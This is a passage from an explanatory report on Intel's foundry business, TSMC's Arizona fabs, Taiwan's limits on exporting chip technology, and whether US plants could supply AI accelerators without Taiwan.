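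On the October earnings call, a Bank of America analyst asked when customers would move from evaluating Intel's nodes to handing over finished designs. *英特尔：PC先塌，代工仍“稍后再说”* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that Tan wouldn't discuss individual customers. He expected packaging announcements within two quarters but gave no dates for 18A or 14A, the node after it. Intel's shares fell by almost 30% during the next day's trading, though a poor forecast for PC chips also contributed.

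Three weeks later, on 18 November, Tan said Intel had "just signed the first customer" for 18A. *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unnamed company will use 18A-P, an improved version that Intel has been making in small trial batches since June. It also notes that the Japanese chip designer Socionext had already said in August that it would use 18A-P, and that Intel didn't explain how the new deal differs from Socionext's. The Korean report *인텔, 18A-P 첫 외부 고객 확보…파운드리 재건 신호탄?* (박, 2026) adds that Intel hasn't disclosed the volume or when mass production will start, so outsiders can't tell how much revenue to expect.

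Microsoft is a separate and more public customer. It agreed to use Intel's EMIB technology, which connects several chips in one package, for chips that Microsoft designs. That is a foundry sale, but a company can buy Intel's packaging and still get its wafers from TSMC.

Intel is counting on its 14A node for larger orders. In July 2025 it warned investors that it might pause or drop the node if it couldn't find a significant outside customer. A year later it committed to high-volume production in 2028, after trial production for its own products in the second half of 2027. It cited both progress with customers and higher demand for its own chips, so the decision is weaker evidence of outside interest than it may seem. *Intel's $2.1B Foundry Loss Fuels Open AI Chip Play* (Hart, 2026) lists Tesla as a 14A customer. Intel's October results identified no new high-volume customer for the node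 (Blackwood, 2026, *Intel’s Q3’26 financial results*).

The technical signs for 14A are good. Intel released a nearly final design kit on schedule in October. Tom's Hardware's *Intel 14A defect density is dropping faster than the company expected* quotes Intel's chief financial officer as saying "we have not seen this performance since 22nm", the node Jon Y associates with Intel at its best. In January, Intel expected customers to make firm choices in the second half of 2026 or the first half of 2027, a period that is now almost half over.

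### Losses, the government's stake and Ohio

Intel's foundry division is still losing a great deal of money, but less each quarter. *Intel Posts Results, Losses Mount For Foundry Unit* (Lapedus, 2026) gives the figures for early 2026, and *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss* (Hsiao, 2026) gives the most recent loss.

| Quarter | Foundry revenue | Operating loss | Loss per dollar of revenue |
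|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Q4 2025 | $4.5 billion | $2.5 billion | 56 cents |
| Q1 2026 | $5.4 billion | $2.4 billion | 44 cents |
| Q2 2026 | $5.8 billion | $2.1 billion | 36 cents |
| Q3 2026 | $6.7 billion | $1.9 billion | 28 cents |

Almost all of this revenue comes from Intel's own product groups, which pay the foundry division for their wafers. A higher internal price would shrink the foundry's loss but cut the product groups' profit by the same amount. Lower costs on 18A are a real gain, but only outside orders would show that other companies are willing to pay the foundry's prices.

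The four losses add up to $8.9 billion, coincidentally the same amount the US government agreed to invest in Intel in August 2025. The Commerce Department had finalized a CHIPS Act award of up to $7.86 billion for Intel in November 2024 and had paid out $2.2 billion of it. To fund this investment, the Trump administration converted the remaining $5.7 billion, along with $3.2 billion from a programme for secure military chips, into a stake of about 10% in the company.

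The conversion gave taxpayers a stake they could sell, but it weakened the conditions on the award. Intel received the $5.7 billion earlier than planned, and Commerce dropped the project milestones that had governed the payments. The government can also buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share if the company's ownership of the foundry business falls below 51%. That discourages Intel from separating its factories from its product teams, even though Jon Y blames their closeness for the two years Intel lost at 10 nanometres.

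The biggest setback to Intel's American plans is in Ohio. In 2022 Intel announced two fabs near Columbus for $20 billion, with production due to start in 2025. In February 2025 it delayed the first fab's opening to 2030 or 2031, and that July Tan slowed construction further to match demand. *Intel Foundry a Last Chance*, by damnang2, quotes him as saying of the expansion he inherited that Intel "invested too much, too fast".

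Demand has since caught up, at least for Intel's own server processors, which it can't make fast enough. In July 2026 Intel raised its capital spending for the year to more than $20 billion and forecast significantly more for 2027, nearly all of it in the United States. It gave no new date for its Ohio project.

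## Whether American fabs could supply AI chips without Taiwan

Intel doesn't expect volume production on 14A before 2028, so for now TSMC's Phoenix site is the closest thing the United States has to a replacement for Taiwan. In a January 2025 answer to Stratechery, Jon Y said he expected the site to keep some value if Taiwan's fabs stopped. But he also said one could argue that Arizona would stop being commercially viable within two years without "the R&D flowing from Hsinchu", where TSMC has its headquarters and main research base. He didn't explain the two-year figure, and he added that in a crisis like that "all the assumptions should be reconsidered".

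### What Hsinchu provides

Jon Y's description of a node as an accumulation of working steps explains most of the dependence on Taiwan. N2 builds on years of results from N3 and earlier nodes. Engineers in Phoenix could keep running N4 from the existing instructions, but to develop a new node, they would need people who know why each step is there and what else TSMC tried.

Much of that knowledge passes from person to person. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and fellow guest Dylan Patel, Jon Y said someone in the industry had told him that masters of etching used to train apprentices in America, but the apprentices stopped coming and the craft moved to Taiwan. He gave National Tsing Hua University in Hsinchu as an example of where the masters teach now. He also described how TSMC ran its research through the night for a year or two to finish its FinFET node and beat Samsung.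 That would be hard to repeat in Phoenix, where 12-hour days have already caused trouble.

The suppliers who tune TSMC's chemicals and explain its machines hold another large part of the knowledge. Jon Y told Stratechery TSMC's materials are almost all Japanese and that he couldn't imagine anyone catching up with Japan in chemicals. Talking about China, he said rebuilding a node around a different machine would add so much uncertainty that it made even him anxious.

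In a Taiwan crisis, though, this dependence on suppliers would partly help Arizona, because several of them are not Taiwanese. ASML is Dutch, Applied Materials and Lam Research are American, and the photoresist maker JSR is Japanese. Phoenix could still get machines, repairs and photoresist as long as shipping from Japan continued. Some other supplies are less secure, such as sulphuric acid, which TSMC's supplier stores in Arizona but does not make there.

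A working fab can still lose customers if its technology falls behind. In his Hear This Idea interview, Jon Y said Japan's Rapidus would reach 2 nanometres a year or two after its rivals, when fewer customers would spend hundreds of millions of dollars designing chips for it. An Arizona fab stuck on N4 or N3 would have the same problem if its rivals kept advancing. But if Taiwan's fabs had stopped, Arizona would have lost its biggest rival. Samsung and Intel couldn't replace TSMC's volume quickly, so customers would probably pay more for Arizona's ageing chips than they do today.

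Two years therefore looks too short for a crisis that shuts Taiwan's fabs. It better fits a milder case in which Taiwan keeps producing but new technology stops reaching Arizona.

### Taiwan's limits on exporting new nodes

Taiwan's government already restricts which technology TSMC can use abroad. In late 2025, officials described a rule called N-2, under which overseas fabs may use only technology at least two generations behind the newest in Taiwan. The earlier rule required a gap of only one generation.

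How much this matters depends on what counts as a generation. TSMC plans to start making A14, the node after A16, in Taiwan in 2028. If N2, A16 and A14 are three generations, TSMC could make N2 in Arizona from that year. If A16 is only a version of N2, TSMC would have to wait for the node after A14.

On the looser count, construction is as much a limit as the law. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, reports that machines were due to start arriving at the second fab in the fourth quarter of 2026 and at the third in September 2027. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) puts the target for N3 volume production at the second fab in the second half of 2027. If the third fab takes about as long after its first machines arrive, it will start volume production in the second half of 2028. TSMC has said that fab will make N2 or A16. N2 entered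 volume production in Taiwan at the end of 2025, so Arizona would be about three years behind on N2. On N3, it will be nearly five years behind.

Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus* (2026) reports that TSMC now plans to make A14 in Arizona as well. The company broke ground on the fifth fab on 4 December 2026 but gave no date for production there.

TSMC's own forecast is fairly hopeful. In April 2025, before TSMC added another $100 billion to the plan, Wei said that about 30% of the company's capacity for N2 and newer nodes would be in Arizona once the site was complete. Under the N-2 rule, however, Arizona's nodes would always be older than Taiwan's best.

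People disagree about whether that is good enough for AI. Nvidia's Blackwell processors use a version of N4, although Apple was selling phones with N3 chips before Blackwell came out, so a leading AI chip doesn't have to be on the newest node. But Dylan Patel told Dwarkesh Patel that AI companies need to move to each new node as soon as possible, because data centres have limited power and newer chips do more work with it. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, uses N3, which Arizona can't yet make. A fab two generations behind could supply AI chips that work well, but they would cost more to run than the best ones from Taiwan.

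### One accelerator, step by step

Making the wafer is only one stage in producing an AI accelerator, and most of the other stages still happen in Asia. The table lists the stages for an Nvidia accelerator, from design to finished server.

| Step | Main locations in late 2026 | Planned in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Mostly the US | Already there |
| Processor wafers | Taiwan, with N4 also in Phoenix | N3 in the second half of 2027, then N2, A16 and A14 |
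| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea, Taiwan and Japan | SK Hynix plant in Indiana from the second half of 2028 |
| Advanced packaging | Taiwan | Amkor from early 2028, TSMC later |
| Server assembly | Taiwan, Mexico and the US | More assembly in Texas |

Phoenix has made the most progress on wafers, which now include Nvidia's Blackwell processors. Even a modest number of wafers can produce many accelerators. A standard wafer has room for about 64 chips of 800 square millimetres. If 60% are usable, counting those with a few faulty sections switched off, that leaves 38. Blackwell joins two large chips, so each wafer yields 19 accelerators. At 10,000 wafers a month, half of what TSMC planned for Arizona in 2020, that makes about 2.3 million accelerators a year. For comparison, Dylan Patel estimated that Nvidia made close to 6 million of its previous generation, Hopper, over 2023 and 2024.

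This fits what Jon Y told Hear This Idea in 2023, that TSMC is "very good at making more stuff if you pay them for it". He put AI-type chips at about 7% of its revenue then, against about 20% for Apple, so TSMC had plenty of room to shift production. A year later he told Dwarkesh Patel that TSMC could meet AI demand, but that 2026 and 2027 would be critical. By then the industry would have to believe the money was there, and he thought AI needed to become as big an opportunity as the smartphone. He called N2 "a monstrosity" that made no economic sense without huge spending by about five customers. TSMC has since added $200 billion to its plans in Arizona alone, so it evidently believes in the demand.

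### Memory

Those 2.3 million accelerators would need about 18 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), at eight stacks each. Each stack is a pile of memory chips that feeds data to the processor quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung make most HBM in South Korea. Micron is American, but it makes much of its advanced memory in Taiwan and Japan.

In 2023, Jon Y called memory the main bottleneck for AI hardware. He meant the time and power it takes to move data, but memory is also one of the largest gaps in American production. SK Hynix's plant in Indiana will stack and package memory chips made in South Korea. Micron is building a memory fab in Idaho and expects its first wafers in mid-2027.

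Even Korean memory depends partly on Taiwan. Jon Y told Stratechery that HBM now has "elements of logic" because it has to manage the flow of data. In HBM4, the newest type, a logic chip at the bottom of the stack manages that flow, and SK Hynix gets the chip from TSMC. If Taiwan's fabs stopped, SK Hynix would have to find another manufacturer and probably redesign the chip.

### Advanced packaging

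After the wafer is finished, someone has to connect the processor chips to the memory. For Nvidia, TSMC uses a method called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). TSMC first mounts the processors and the memory stacks side by side on a layer with very fine wiring (chip on wafer). It then cuts this layer into units and fixes each one to a substrate, a small board that links it to the rest of the server.

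TSMC has no packaging plant in Arizona yet. TrendForce reported earlier that the company's first one there was due to break ground by the third quarter of 2026, and that only part of the planned site might be running before 2029. Until packaging starts there, Blackwell wafers made in Phoenix have to go to Taiwan to become usable accelerators.

Amkor, an American packaging company, should be ready sooner. SemiMedia reports that it aims to finish building its Arizona plant by mid-2027 and start production in early 2028. In June 2026, TSMC and Amkor signed a ten-year agreement on American packaging and testing, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in U.S* (2026). TSMC will buy these services from Amkor, according to Evertiq's *TSMC partners with Amkor to accelerate advanced packaging in US* (2026). Evertiq's *Amkor expands Arizona campus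 to $12 billion investment* (2026) reports that in September Amkor added 60,000 square metres of cleanroom to its plans, for a total of about 93,000, nearly triple the original size. The number of accelerators the plant could package can't be calculated from its floor space.

The timing also depends on which steps Amkor does. Before the June agreement, TrendForce relayed reports that TSMC would keep the chip-on-wafer stage for its own Arizona plants and leave the substrate stage to Amkor. If that is still the plan, wafers would still have to cross the Pacific for the chip-on-wafer stage and come back for the substrate stage when Amkor opens in 2028, unless TSMC's plant were also ready. If the new agreement gives Amkor both stages, the US could package accelerators from start to finish about a year earlier.

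Jon Y was relaxed about this part of the chain when he spoke to Hsu. He said fabrication, packaging and testing already happen in different parts of the world, and "that can be moved". He cited the packaging plants Intel had set up abroad. Amkor's plans suggest that packaging can be moved, but moving the kind AI chips need has taken years and billions of dollars.

He compared the final assembly of electronics to shoemaking, which has been leaving China for countries such as Vietnam and Indonesia. He said the location of assembly depends on what consumers will pay. Server assembly is moving to the United States faster than chip packaging. In April 2025, Nvidia announced that Foxconn would build AI servers in Houston and Wistron would build them in Fort Worth, with mass production to follow in 12 to 15 months. Those factories still import many of their parts from Asia.

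### The January 2026 trade agreement

Washington wants much more of this chain to move to the US. Under a trade agreement announced on 15 January 2026, Taiwanese companies are to invest at least $250 billion in American chips, energy and AI, and Taiwan's government is to guarantee another $250 billion of credit. In return, the US capped its general tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15%.

The agreement also rewards Taiwanese companies for building US fabs by exempting some of their chip imports from any national-security tariff, an incentive that is worth more the higher the tariff is. While a company is building a fab, it can import chips equal to 2.5 times the fab's planned capacity without paying the tariff. Once the fab is finished, the allowance drops to 1.5 times. A company building a fab for 10,000 wafers a month could thus import the equivalent of 25,000 a month tariff-free during construction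 and 15,000 afterwards.

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said the aim was to bring 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to America. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, replied in February that this was impossible, because an ecosystem built over decades couldn't simply relocate. Her objection is persuasive, because even Wei's 30% covered only TSMC's newest nodes. Lutnick's target also included suppliers and older chips, and there is much less reason to move those. TSMC announced its extra $100 billion six months after the agreement, but it attributes that expansion to strong demand from US customers.

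### If Taiwan's fabs stopped

Jon Y lives in Taiwan and clearly dislikes discussing this. He told Hear This Idea that people should stop treating TSMC as a geopolitical bargaining chip, because in any conflict "it's the first thing to get blown up". When Hsu raised the subject, Jon Y said that invading a fortified island across 100 miles of sea would be very difficult. He thought a blockade was possible but didn't accept Hsu's suggestion that China would impose one simply because it had grown richer. He stressed that he was not a military expert.

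In a blockade of Taiwan, engineers in Hsinchu might still help the Phoenix fab remotely as long as the power and internet cables kept working. If an attack destroyed the research site, that help would end at once, and the Phoenix staff would have to rely on their own knowledge.

If Taiwan had stopped shipping in late 2026, TSMC's Phoenix site could have kept making Blackwell chips, but the US could not have readily packaged them in quantity. Intel does advanced packaging in New Mexico, but Nvidia would have had to adapt its design to Intel's methods. By 2029, if the companies keep to their schedules, the US could make N3 chips and package them domestically, using memory from South Korea. It could then produce AI accelerators without Taiwan, though the supply would be much smaller than today's and no longer on the newest node.

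Even then, losing Taiwan's older fabs would be a problem. When Dwarkesh Patel asked what would happen if nothing left Taiwan again, Jon Y answered that people worry about AI and the leading edge, but "you're not going to get your fridge", or your car. Dylan Patel gave most of the detail and estimated that Taiwan makes 80% of the world's 28-nanometre chips. AI servers need these cheaper chips too. Nearly every server has a small controller that lets staff monitor and restart it remotely, and TSMC makes most of these controllers for Aspeed, a Taiwanese company.
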